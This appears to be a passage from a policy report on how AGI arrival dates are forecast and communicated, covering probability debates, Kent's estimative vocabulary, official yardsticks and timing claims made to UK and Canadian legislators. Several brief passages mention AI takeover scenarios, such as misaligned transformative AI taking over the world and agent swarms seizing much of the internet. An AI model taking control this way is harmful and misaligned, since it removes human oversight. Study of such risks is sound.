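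An inductive estimate is based on past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that choosing a reference class is always partly intuitive, but they think this harms some estimates more than others. A car insurer's estimate might change by 20% with a different data set, which the insurer can tolerate. Greece's possible exit from the euro in 2015 could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of currency. The reference classes proposed for extinction by AI include animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, and neither provides any evidence about whether people could lose control of a superintelligent machine.

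A deductive estimate comes from a trusted theory, and no such theory exists for AI. Scientists can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact, which nobody has observed, because they have seen thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size.

That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament spent months trying to persuade each other. Afterwards, the middle half of AI experts still put the probability of extinction by AI before 2100 anywhere between 0.25% and 12%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't help us choose between these estimates, because errors about very rare events hardly affect the forecaster's score. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a perfect forecaster with one who is perfect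 except that they never give a probability below 1%. Telling the two apart with 95% confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

### How far the argument reaches arrival dates

An estimate of the risk of extinction from AI has to include a view on both when powerful AI will arrive and what it will do. Narayanan and Kapoor found forecasters' reasoning especially thin on what it will do, so the argument against giving probabilities should be somewhat weaker for forecasts of the arrival date alone.

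The objection about scoring barely applies here, because forecasters rarely give AGI by 2040 or 2050 a chance of one in a million. They give figures such as 20% or 60%, and errors in figures like these show up quickly. If a kind of event happens 40% of the time, a forecaster who says 40% has about a 95% chance of outscoring one who says 20% after roughly 60 questions. Those questions would have to be about nearer milestones, and skill at forecasting milestones may not carry over to AGI itself.

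The disagreement is also smaller, at least for distant dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give AGI a chance of about 40% by 2050, while Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects AGI earlier than most prominent forecasters, gives it a little under 90%. The definitions differ, but the second estimate is roughly twice the first, whereas the gaps in the tournament were hundredfold. The ratio between optimists and sceptics is much larger for dates in the next few years, and urgent measures depend on those dates.

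The objections to induction and deduction apply better to AGI timelines. Davidson acknowledges that his reference classes are weak. Narayanan and Kapoor directly criticise forecasts that assume AGI will need about as much computation as a brain, and call that assumption far more tenuous than those behind asteroid models. Extrapolating METR's time horizon avoids this assumption but requires a guess about which horizon would amount to AGI.

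Narayanan and Kapoor draw the line roughly here. They support forecasting AI milestones and economic effects, and think measures that impose little burden, such as preparing for economic disruption, can be adopted with less justification than restrictions on AI development. Whether a parliament may use an uncertain date would then depend on what the date is used to justify.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to AGI dates because the event is badly defined. When they wrote, Metaculus users gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that figure, but the question defined a match as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which they thought was too weak a standard to matter for policy.

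Some researchers go further and deny that AGI is a single threshold, since AI systems can be expert at one task and hopeless at a similar one. Sarma and colleagues reply that "all tasks at expert level" is a coherent threshold even if progress is uneven, but they concede that the unevenness makes progress hard to judge. A system that beats people in 80% of fields could be close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% contain. They also suggest that the field may lack shared standards for what counts as evidence, in which case more data alone would not settle the disputes. They give a low reliability rating to predictions of a specific year and a high one to the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates.

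### The number inside a decision

People who defend probabilities often say that refusing to state one doesn't remove it. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi responded to a physicist's criticism of the model behind *AI 2027*. He objected that the physicist wanted such a model to meet the standards of physics before anyone used it for real choices. He wrote that "you don't get to punt the decisions", and that people will make them with or without a good model.

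Suppose an emergency plan costs £10 million and would save £200 million if AGI arrived within five years, but nothing otherwise. Judged only by its expected savings and cost, the plan is worth buying if the chance of that is above 5%. A parliament that rejects the plan because nobody can know the date is acting as though the chance were below 5%.

This argument proves less than its defenders sometimes claim. The vote is consistent with members putting the chance at 4%, or at 0.1%, or having no settled opinion. They may also have doubted the £200 million figure, or wanted to spend the money on a hospital. A decision shows at most whether the members put the chance above or below a threshold. A parliament can therefore often manage with a rough comparison, but it still has to make one, and saying that "nobody can know" doesn't support either answer.

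*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) was a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. Molly Hickman worked for Metaculus, as the article discloses, so she had a professional interest in forecasting. She pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor make predictions of their own, for example that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and she asked how large the increase would be. The question is fair, but they can be consistent without answering it. A doctor can know that a treatment raises a patient's risk without knowing the original risk.

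Hickman's example from the war in Ukraine is better. In the weeks before the invasion, President Biden called it a "distinct possibility" while some commentators wrote that it would not happen. The probability on Metaculus was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Unlike the articles, the numbers showed how far opinion had moved. But the case is limited as evidence about AGI, because invasions have many precedents, the answer came within eleven weeks, and Hickman chose a successful forecast after the outcome was known.

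Numbers can also be checked against one another. Hickman imagines someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at around one in a million, but who would raise it to one in a thousand after a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, to which the person gives a 1% chance. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching a risk of one in a thousand alone contributes a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the person's original estimate. If Hickman had written "very unlikely" and "somewhat worrying" instead, nobody could have found the mistake. The same check works on a witness who gives one probability for AGI by 2035 and another for AGI by 2035 if investment continues.

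### Ord's argument from disagreement

Toby Ord accepts that the evidence is too thin to establish a date, and argues for a very wide probability distribution. In his essay for Forethought, he describes how widely informed people disagree. In February 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI equivalent to a country of geniuses would exist "almost certainly no later than 2030". Ege Erdil, who co-founded Epoch AI, had a median estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work.

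Ord argues that someone who gives a narrow range of dates must think that equally informed people who disagree are very unlikely to be right. But among equals, the other person sees things more clearly about half the time. Many of those who disagree also come from other fields and use evidence and rules of thumb that no single person is well placed to judge.

Suppose three equally well-informed people put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 60%, 20% and 4%. If each of them gave the three views equal weight, they would all say 28%. The first can stay at 60% only by giving the others almost no weight. The third has just as much reason to revise their estimate, so deference doesn't always favour a later date. A commenter on the Forethought essay reported that taking other people's views into account had made their forecast only slightly wider and later, and had raised the chance they gave to a very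 early arrival.

Ord adds that the experts' own distributions are already wide. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Erdil each forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were very different, but their curves had the same shape and overlapped a lot. Ord thinks combining the three would be a reasonable approach. Since then, Kokotajlo's forecast has moved later and Erdil's earlier.

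Ord's own median for the arrival of transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He gives it about a one in five chance of arriving within five years. He prefers this threshold, AI that changes civilisation, to AGI, and adds that such a system could take over the world if its goals were wrong. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), recorded on 2 July, his median was still 2038, although he said he could not rule out an arrival within nine months. METR's report on Anthropic appeared four months later, so neither figure reflects it.

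Ord's interval of 3 to 100 years is wide, but it is inconsistent with both Amodei's near-certainty about 2030 and the view that transformative AI is surely more than thirty years away. Ord accepts that "no idea when it will happen" would summarize such a forecast better than a single year, but says that the phrase leaves out real information.

Ord also warns against treating wide uncertainty as permission to choose a convenient date. A mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year shouldn't plan as if it won't erupt just because experts also find that outcome credible. Ord expects many ministers to reason like this mayor. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake, as a company would if it planned as though AGI were certain by 2028 because that date justifies its spending. Ord also thinks governments can't wait for the uncertainty to clear, since it probably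 won't until AGI is imminent.

The weak point of Ord's argument is its assumption that the people whose opinions it averages are equals. The 28% average depends on who is on the list. Adding ten sceptical economists would lower it, and adding ten employees of AI companies would probably raise it. Choosing whose opinions count is the reference-class problem again, with people in place of technologies. People also stop being equals when some have seen evidence that others haven't, as METR's staff had after eleven weeks inside Anthropic. Ord's argument is a good reason for most outsiders to avoid a narrow forecast, but a much weaker reason to choose 2038 over some other year in the 2030s or 2040s.

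### Ranges of probability

A forecast can cover a wide range of dates and still give an exact probability of arrival by a particular date. Ord, for example, gives transformative AI a 50% chance by 2038. Supporters of imprecise probability would also allow an answer such as "somewhere between 30% and 70%". They represent an opinion by a set of probabilities that the evidence permits, without choosing among them.

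If an urn holds 100 balls and between 10 and 40 of them are red, the chance of drawing a red ball is between 10% and 40%. The description doesn't justify choosing 25% or any other exact figure. But a person can still use the fact that drawing a red ball is less likely than getting heads on a fair coin, without inventing a number.

A range also indicates how strong the evidence for a forecast is. AI as Normal Technology notes that the usual scoring rules assume a forecaster's true belief is a single value, when it "tends to be a wide range", and so reward forecasters for reporting the average of that range. Someone who suspects that the chance could be anything from 1% to 19% therefore reports 10%, as does someone who has counted a thousand similar cases and found that a hundred succeeded. A committee that sees only the 10% can't tell which kind of evidence is behind it.

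New evidence updates every probability in a range. If Davidson's range for AGI by 2036 is 1% to 18%, and we then see progress that is three times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't, the range becomes about 3% to 40%. It is now much wider in percentage points, even though everyone agrees about the evidence. A range from 0% to 100% would be useless, because no ordinary evidence would narrow it.

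Critics of imprecise probability also question how the ends of a range are chosen. If nobody can justify 8% as the probability, it is hard to see how anyone could justify 18% rather than 25% as the upper limit. This objection is right in principle but often matters little in practice. A measure that is worthwhile whenever the chance exceeds 0.5% is worthwhile at 1%, 18% or 25%. When the threshold falls inside the range, the range alone isn't enough to decide, and a parliament needs some rule for deciding without a single probability.

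Narayanan and Kapoor come close to this position when they recommend policies that suit "a range of possible estimates of AI risk" and would do some good even if the risk were negligible. Hickman asks what range they have in mind. A reader commenting under their essay argues that such policies should also do well if the risk is high. Testing policies only against the low end of the range amounts to assuming that the risk is low.

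### Forecasts that affect the outcome

Unlike a forecast of an asteroid's path, a forecast of AGI can affect when AGI arrives, an effect social scientists call reflexivity. As Sarma and colleagues describe it, an early date attracts money and talent and may speed up development, while a late one may reduce investment. An early date can also alarm governments, which may then slow development.

Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals, is an example of a forecast that helped to fulfil itself. The chip industry built its planning documents around it, and Gordon Moore later said that companies kept to the curve because they believed they would fall behind otherwise. Belsunces Gonçalves is critical of the same process in AI, arguing that hype creates the impression that an opportunity will soon be gone, which pushes investors to commit money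 before they have good evidence. Sarma and colleagues think a shared timeline can also be useful, because it helps people coordinate safety research and prepare regulation.

Suppose that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2032 if investors believe it is near, and a 10% chance if they don't. Publishing a forecast of 50% would attract investment, which would make the forecast correct. A published forecast of 10% would also be correct, because investors would stay away. Two forecasters could therefore give different probabilities and each be right about the chance of AGI if their own forecast were published.

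If a forecast alarms governments into acting, there may be no figure that would still be correct once published. Suppose that governments will order a pause if the published chance of AGI by 2032 is 30% or more, and that a pause would cut the real chance from 40% to 15%. Publishing any figure of 30% or more would reduce the real chance to 15%, while publishing a lower figure would leave it at 40%, so every published figure would be wrong. If governments instead reacted gradually as the published figure rose, there would usually be a figure that remained correct after publication, but finding it would require predicting the politics as well as the technology.

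The solution is to publish two conditional forecasts, 40% without a pause and 15% with one. Both can be correct whatever the government does. The AI Futures Project now publishes the first kind, forecasting what will happen if nobody deliberately slows development.

Even the condition "if nobody slows development" is ambiguous. A reader of AI as Normal Technology points out that one can estimate the danger from an asteroid without considering human action, but that this is impossible for AI because people have to build it. Companies already test their systems, delay some releases and pause some training, for commercial reasons as well as for safety. A forecaster has to decide how much of this counts as normal development and how much as slowing down. Two forecasters who decide differently can give different dates even if they agree about everything else.

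## How people understand words such as "close" and "likely"

Most people who talk about when AGI will arrive use phrases such as "close", "may come within a few years" or "unlikely this decade" instead of giving a probability. Each listener turns the phrase into rough odds, which may be very different from the speaker's. The CIA ran into this problem in 1951.

### Sherman Kent's "serious possibility"

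In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates told senior US officials that they should consider an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to run the office, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the chairman of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the chairman, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

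Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. This troubled him more than the chairman's surprise did, because the board members had worked over the sentence together and believed they agreed on it. It was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and Kent wondered whether they had really agreed on any of the others.

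A *Harvard Business Review* article, quoted in Collins's teaching chapter *Words of estimative probability*, describes Kent himself as puzzled by the phrase. But by Kent's own account, he saw no problem with it until a reader asked. His account is plausible, because writers know which odds they mean, so their own words seem clear to them.

Kent's story relies on his memory of a handful of colleagues thirteen years earlier. David Wark, who consulted Kent about the problem, carried out a survey. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports general agreement about "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions. A witness who calls AGI "probable" by 2040 is therefore more likely to be understood than one who says it "may well" arrive by then.

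Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to set fixed meanings for phrases that express probability. They first collected eleven phrases and gave each its own odds, but their evidence could not support such fine distinctions. They then started with the numbers instead and kept five levels. Kent later accepted several other phrases as equivalents.

| Kent's term | Probability | Some accepted equivalents |
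|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take 6 | highly likely, virtually certain |
| Probable | 75%, give or take 12 | likely, we believe |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take 10 | chances a little better (or less) |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take 10 | unlikely, we doubt |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take 5 | |

In Kent's table, "we believe" means a chance of about 75%, but few readers would guess that from the words alone. By that definition, a company that wrote "we believe AGI will arrive by 2030" would be claiming a chance of 63% to 87%.

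The table has no row for "possible", or for "may", "might" and "could", which Kent treated as its equivalents. He wanted to keep these words for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and his first rule was never to attach an adjective to "possible". "It is possible that AGI will arrive within five years" would then be a complete answer from someone who thinks the evidence can't support a probability. A government would take it as a warning to make some preparations, although Kent saw that readers would stop noticing such warnings if writers also used these words for trivial matters.

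Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", resisted an agreed vocabulary. One told him that artificial definitions gave language a false precision. Kent replied that a phrase such as "distinctly possible" lets a writer suggest odds without taking responsibility for them. But he admitted that the poets had one strong argument, that many readers are poets too and will miss an exact meaning however carefully the writer chooses the word. He gave up trying to get the vocabulary agreed.

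### Official yardsticks

Several official bodies have since adopted probability yardsticks, which are tables like Kent's that tie words to numbers, but their ranges differ. "Likely" means 55% to 75% in UK intelligence assessments, 55% to 80% under the US Intelligence Community Directive 203, and 66% to 100% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The next table applies all three yardsticks to the same probabilities.

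| Probability | UK intelligence | US intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | realistic possibility | unlikely | about as likely as not |
| 60% | likely | likely | about as likely as not |
| 70% | likely | likely | likely |
| 78% | no term | likely | likely |
| 85% | highly likely | very likely | likely |

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give AGI a roughly 40% chance of arriving by 2050. An analyst in London and one in Washington could both correctly describe that chance, the first as a "realistic possibility" and the second as "unlikely". A legislator who read both assessments would probably think the analysts disagreed.

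Assigning official probability ranges to terms such as "very likely" works only if readers know the ranges. In a study published in 2014, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues gave members of the public in 24 countries sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and asked what probability each one conveyed. Some participants read the sentences as published, and others read them with the official range printed beside each term. People generally gave probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely". Answers were closer to the official meaning when the ranges were printed, and the pattern was much the same in every country.

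If people read statements about AGI in the same way, "very unlikely within five years" will sound more alarming than the speaker meant, and "very likely by 2050" will sound less certain. Printing the range in the sentence adds a few characters and should reduce both errors, though it didn't remove them in the study.

### The Turing Institute's "realistic possibility"

On 23 September 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, published a report on the risks of the most advanced AI. The Indian broadcaster NDTV quotes the report's claim that there is a "realistic possibility" of "superintelligent" systems, which exceed human abilities at almost all important cognitive tasks, within five years. This claim specifies an event and a deadline, but it specifies a probability only if the institute was using the UK yardstick, on which "realistic possibility"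 means at least 40% but less than 50%.

A 40% to 50% chance by 2031 would put the institute much closer to the AI Futures Project, whose members are known for early dates, than to the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. Those experts give only about a 20% chance by 2039 to a standard that is in most ways easier to meet. In ordinary English, however, someone could call a 10% chance a realistic possibility, and many of those experts could then agree with the sentence.

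The phrase appears again in a passage quoted in Qazinform's *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks*, which describes wide agreement that catastrophic risk from AI is a "realistic possibility" in the near or medium term. The official meaning hardly fits there, because it would mean experts broadly agree on a nearly even chance of catastrophe within a fairly short time. Most AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or less. Catastrophe covers more than extinction, but probably not enough to explain the difference. A "possibility of risk" is also hard to put a number on, because a risk is already a possibility.

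Neither news account mentions a yardstick or gives a percentage. The second passage suggests that the institute used the phrase in its everyday sense, so it could be wrong to tell a committee that the institute gives superintelligence a 40% to 50% chance by 2031. A member who wants to rely on the sentence should ask the institute for its figure.

The claim also changed as journalists repeated it. NDTV opens by reporting a "realistic possibility" that people will lose control of superintelligent machines within five years. In the passages NDTV quotes, the institute uses that phrase only for the arrival of such machines. It says separately that human control "could disappear" if AI systems devise strategies that institutions can't properly evaluate and act faster than organisations can respond. Qazinform applies the claim to the machines' arrival, but replaces "realistic possibility" with "could"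 and "almost all important cognitive tasks" with all cognitive tasks.

Suppose the chance of superintelligence within five years is 45%, and people would lose control of it in one case out of five. The chance of losing control would then be 9%. A reader who knew the UK yardstick but read only NDTV's first sentence would put that chance at about 45%.

### What "close" can mean

No official yardstick covers "close", and it would be hard to write one, because the word can measure at least three different distances.

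"Close" can refer to time, as in "a few years away", but the number of years people have in mind changes. Forethought cites an essay by the policy researcher Helen Toner on how the meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have shifted. Before ChatGPT, people with "short" timelines typically expected AGI in 10 to 20 years, while those with "long" timelines saw no sign that it would arrive within 30 years. Many people with long timelines now expect human-level AI in 10 to 20 years. Somebody who has said for a decade that AGI is 15 years away used to have short timelines and now has long ones. What counts as close also depends on the listener's plans, since 15 years is a long time for an emergency planner and a short one for somebody designing a pension system.

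People also use "close" to mean that few problems remain. A researcher who thinks AI lacks only a reliable long-term memory may call AGI close, even though building that memory might take two years or forty. In May 2026, Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of the Indian company AiEnsured, told NDTV why he doubted an early date. He said that the transformer models behind today's chatbots can't reproduce some realistic human behaviour by themselves and that AI also needs "activity models", which predict what people do. An optimist could agree that AI needs activity models and still call AGI close because only one component is missing.

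Finally, "close" can mean that a system performs nearly as well as people do. Readers can infer little about timing from this unless they know how fast the rest of the gap will close. In the 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the median forecasts put 25 years between a system that could do 90% of paid work and one that could do 99% of it.

Longer phrases can be just as vague. *Beyond the AI Hype*, a report for policymakers by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, concludes that transformative impacts "could emerge within years rather than decades". "Could" gives no probability, and it is unclear whether 15 years counts as years or decades. The report defines these impacts broadly, as "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", which a large recession might also cause.

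### What company leaders and a sceptic have said

At Google's developer conference in May 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that AGI was "on the horizon". NDTV reports that he then told a journalist from Axios that he expected it by 2029 or 2030. The second statement is much more useful because it can turn out to be wrong, but he didn't give a probability. If he means that AGI is as likely as not by 2030, he also thinks there is an even chance that it will come later. If he is 90% sure that it will come by 2030, he is making a much stronger claim. NDTV summarises his prediction as AGI "within 3-4 years", which most readers would take as a deadline.

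A month later his own company published the paper *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which calls human-level AGI "a concrete next-decade target" for many of the largest AI organisations. People can set a target they expect to miss, so a target isn't a forecast. "Next-decade" could mean the 2030s or the next ten years, and only the latter includes 2029.

Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke at a summit in India in February 2026, and NDTV reported his view that AGI could arrive "as early as 2028". Taken literally, that is the earliest date he finds plausible, which doesn't tell us when he expects AGI. A person with a 5% chance for 2028 and a median of 2045 could say the same thing. NDTV also treats "superintelligence" and AGI as roughly the same event, although many people in the field use "superintelligence" for something far more capable.

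In January 2025, according to Forethought, Dario Amodei wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". A month later he wrote that AI comparable to a country of geniuses would exist "possibly by 2026 or 2027", and almost certainly no later than 2030. Kent's table lists no odds for "possibly" and about 93% for "almost certainly". "Most likely" is ambiguous, because it may mean that the chance is above half, or only that those two years are more likely than any other two. The two statements also describe slightly different events, so it is hard to tell whether Amodei had become less confident or had only explained himself better.

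More recent warnings also leave the probability unclear. In an essay on 12 September 2026, Amodei raised the possibility that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet. He gave an event and a time frame, but readers cannot tell from "could" how likely he thought it was. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* argues that analysts should consider what could happen separately from how likely it is, because the severity of an outcome is little guide to its probability. A word such as "serious" makes the two easy to confuse, since a "serious possibility" can mean a likely outcome or a terrible one.

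Relative dates cause a different mistake. In 2024 Elon Musk said that AI smarter than the smartest human was "probably next year, within two years", which meant 2026 at the latest. NDTV's May 2026 article gives the year of the quotation, but its opening summary says Musk forecast AGI "possibly within the next two years". The summary moves the deadline from 2026 to 2028 and changes "probably" to "possibly", though Musk had said nothing new.

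Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, claimed a wide consensus that AGI would come "sooner rather than later". Someone who expects it in 2028 could agree with that, and so could someone who expects it in 2045. Padmanabhuni said he was "not too optimistic on this reduced timeline". He gave reasons, including a shortage of original training data, but no date or probability. He might think the chance of AGI by 2030 is 2% or 30%, so no one could later check whether he was right, and the same is true of Pichai.

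### Different statements about one forecast

Two people can seem to disagree about AGI when they are describing different parts of the same forecast. For example, Toby Ord's forecast for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years, which is wide enough to be consistent with all of the following statements.

| Statement made in 2026 | What Ord's forecast implies |
|---|---|
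| "It might arrive within two years." | a chance of up to 10% |
| "It probably won't arrive within five years." | about an 80% chance that it won't |
| "It probably won't arrive within ten years." | more than a 50% chance that it won't |
| "It will probably arrive by 2040." | a chance of a little over 50% |
| "It may not arrive this century." | at least a 10% chance that it won't |

Newspapers could report the first statement as a warning and the third as reassurance, as if they conflicted. Ord thinks much of the public disagreement is of this kind. People worried about extinction, and people excited about the technology, talk about the next few years because an early arrival would matter so much. More cautious speakers talk about the years they consider most probable, so both groups could be right.

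Some disagreements are also real, such as the one between Amodei and Ord about 2030, and different wording would not resolve them. Committee members could find out whether two witnesses disagree about the forecast or only use words differently by asking both for the chance of the same event by the same two dates, say 2030 and 2045.

Giving a single year hides even more of the uncertainty. Ord says almost everyone hears "4 years" as something like "between 3 and 5 years", and that people treat a named year as the point at which they may start complaining that nothing has happened. He offers this from experience and doesn't cite an experiment, but it is plausible, since someone who says a train takes four hours doesn't ordinarily mean it may take one hour or twenty-five.

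Ord's own median of 2038 shows how large the error can be. He puts the chance that AGI will have arrived at about 20% by 2031 and 50% by 2038, an average rise of a little over four percentage points a year. If that rate continued for another year, the chance of AGI arriving between 2037 and 2039 would be about 13%. A listener who takes "2038" to mean "2037 to 2039" is therefore nearly certain of something Ord thinks is unlikely. Giving the 80% interval as well would prevent that mistake.

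Ord also expects that naming a single year will damage trust. *AI 2027* was meant to illustrate one important possibility, but many people heard of it as a firm prediction. He fears that if 2027 passes quietly, people will dismiss everyone associated with the scenario, including those who always gave later dates.

### Interests and sincere belief

The belief that AGI is near helps company leaders raise money, hire researchers and get the attention of governments. Vagueness can help too. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that when a technology's use is undefined, investors can each commit to their own idea of it, so a broad promise attracts more kinds of supporters than a narrow one.

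Regulation can give companies reasons to forecast either an early or a late date for AGI. An early forecast may lead to restrictions that a company would rather avoid, but it may also lead to rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, written for the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) says governments should take Anthropic's warning seriously but not let it become a cover for entrenching the American laboratories. Sceptics also have interests. A company that opposes new rules benefits if legislators think AGI is far off, and an academic may have spent a career on methods that current AI would make obsolete.

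The usual reply is that these people mean what they say. Harford (2026) reports in *The problem with P(doom)* that Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within a decade. Some people have also changed jobs over the issue, including Josh Engels, who said he left Google DeepMind's AGI safety team for METR because the stakes had become too high. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, reposted by AI as Normal Technology in 2026 with a new introduction, accepts that forecasters don't intend to mislead but maintains that their numbers are misleading.

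Many of these statements are probably sincere, but that doesn't make them accurate. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to join a company that is trying to build it, where they mostly talk to others who expect it soon. Journalists also hear more from researchers who leave in alarm than from those who stay and aren't worried.

A listener should learn little from a statement that the speaker would probably have made anyway. Suppose a chief executive would call AGI close 90% of the time if the company's private results pointed that way, and 75% of the time if they didn't. A listener who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the results pointed that way should raise that to only about 55% after hearing the statement. The calculation is the same whether the executive is exaggerating for investors or sincerely sees almost any results as good news. A committee can therefore ask what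 evidence would have led him to give a later date, and whether anyone outside the company has seen the results, without having to judge his honesty.

People also mean different things by "hype". When the Centre for Future Generations interviewed people in the EU about "AI hype", some meant overvalued start-ups, some meant companies that put the AI label on everything, and others meant predicted dates that were too early. A speaker who calls AGI "hype" may therefore be talking about company valuations and have no view about when AGI will arrive.

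### A vague claim rewritten

Harford takes up advice from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasters, that a forecast should fix both the event and the deadline. A legislator also needs the probability, the name of the person who gave it, and its basis. Consider a claim of a kind that many speakers make: "AGI is close and could transform society within a few years." Using Ord's forecast, a speaker could replace it with this:

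In a 2026 essay, the philosopher Toby Ord gave a personal estimate of about a 20% chance that by 2031 AI will be powerful enough to take over the world if its goals were wrong, and will be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, and his range of dates is wide mainly because well-informed people disagree so much.

The new version is longer and less exciting. It also changes the event from AGI to transformative AI, which is what Ord forecasts, so a speaker who meant AGI would need a different forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a number can sound authoritative even when it is a guess, so the new version includes the source of the 20%. It leaves out the word "close", and the listener can decide whether a one-in-five chance within five years counts as close.

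## What parliaments have been told about timing

Between December 2025 and November 2026, legislators in the United Kingdom, Canada and the United States heard many claims about the timing of advanced AI, but few included an event, a date, a probability and a source.

### Three dates in one question time

On 3 February 2026 Baroness Berger, a Labour member of the House of Lords, asked the UK government when it expected superintelligence that can surpass human capabilities. Lord Leong replied for the government that there was considerable debate, and that some experts believe AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Hansard, 2026). He gave no government estimate.

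Berger then thanked him for indicating that superintelligent AI was "expected to emerge" over the next couple of years. She had changed "some experts believe it could" to "expected" and moved the date from four or five years away to about 2028, and Leong did not correct her.

A few minutes later Lord Ranger of Northwood, a Conservative, told the House that most experts predict AGI between 2040 and 2045, "if at all". He named no source. His question was about helping small AI companies win government contracts, and he declared an interest as co-founder of a business group that has more than 200 such companies as members. Leong began his reply by calling him "absolutely right to highlight this issue". Leong meant the issue of small companies, but someone skimming the record could think the government had agreed with the forecast.

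Nobody in the exchange compared the three dates. Another Conservative, Lord Markham, asked whether the government was preparing its own long-range forecast, like Elon Musk's, and when the House would see it. Leong answered with figures for public spending on AI.

Ministers had been just as cautious in January. According to Hansard, Leong said on 8 January 2026 that some experts believe AGI could be reached by 2030, but added that "we cannot be sure" how AI will develop over the next five, ten or twenty years. In the same debate Viscount Camrose, for the Conservatives, asked for an internationally agreed definition of AGI, because governments, companies and researchers all use the term differently. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the Lords on 26 January that people dispute both the definition of superintelligence and whether anyone can achieve it. The minister also cited the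 AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, as saying that continued growth in AI capabilities is "almost certain". That claim covers any further improvement, however small, and does not include a probability of superintelligence.

In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a written answer for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the junior minister Kanishka Narayan acknowledges "considerable debate and uncertainty" about AGI but says that the possibility "must be taken seriously". The answer gives no date, though the question was about safety mechanisms and didn't ask for one. Its wording is consistent with either a 5% or a 60% chance of AGI by 2035.

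Ministers can reasonably decline to choose between experts who disagree this much, but Leong's answers described only one end of the disagreement. A member who heard only about 2030 would not have known that the estimate from the largest survey of AI researchers was in the 2040s.

### What "most experts" expect

Lord Ranger's dates are close to the survey results for high-level machine intelligence, but the surveys don't support what he said. The latest AI Impacts survey published when he spoke put a 50% chance of it by 2047, and the next round moved that year to 2042. In the earlier survey, the average forecast probability rose by about two percentage points a year between 2027 and 2047. At that rate, the chance of it arriving in the six years from 2040 to 2045 would be about 12%.

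The average doesn't show how many researchers' own best guess falls in those six years. "Most experts" doesn't give a probability either. If 51 of 100 experts gave AGI a 60% chance by 2045 and the other 49 gave it no chance, most experts would expect it by then, but the average chance would be 31%. Ranger's "if at all" has better support, since the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert later gave a 20% chance that the institute's panel will not agree before 2100 that AGI exists.

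Three weeks after Ranger spoke, Geoffrey Hinton appeared before a Canadian Senate committee studying the effects of AI. Hinton won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that underlies today's AI systems. He told the committee that "most experts believe" AI will become more intelligent than people some time in the next 20 years (Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology, 2026).

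Twenty years from that hearing is February 2046, so Ranger's whole range falls inside Hinton's. The two men described slightly different events, and neither cited a survey, but their claims about expert opinion are compatible. Ranger mentioned the 2040s before turning to global competition, which he saw as more immediate, while Hinton was warning that people may lose control.

Later in the hearing, Hinton compared looking ahead to seeing in fog, where a short distance is clear and then "the wall comes down". He said that nobody has any idea what will happen in ten years, and that ten years ago even an enthusiast like him would not have predicted today's language models. One can believe that machines will overtake people by 2046 without knowing how far they will have got by 2036, but if 2036 is completely unpredictable, confidence about 2046 needs some other support. Hinton offered only the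 opinion of experts, who face the same uncertainty.

When a senator who is a physician brought up Hinton's 2016 predictions about radiologists, Hinton said they "didn't come to pass". Radiologists now work with AI and interpret many more images, and he explained that people will use as much health care as anyone can provide.

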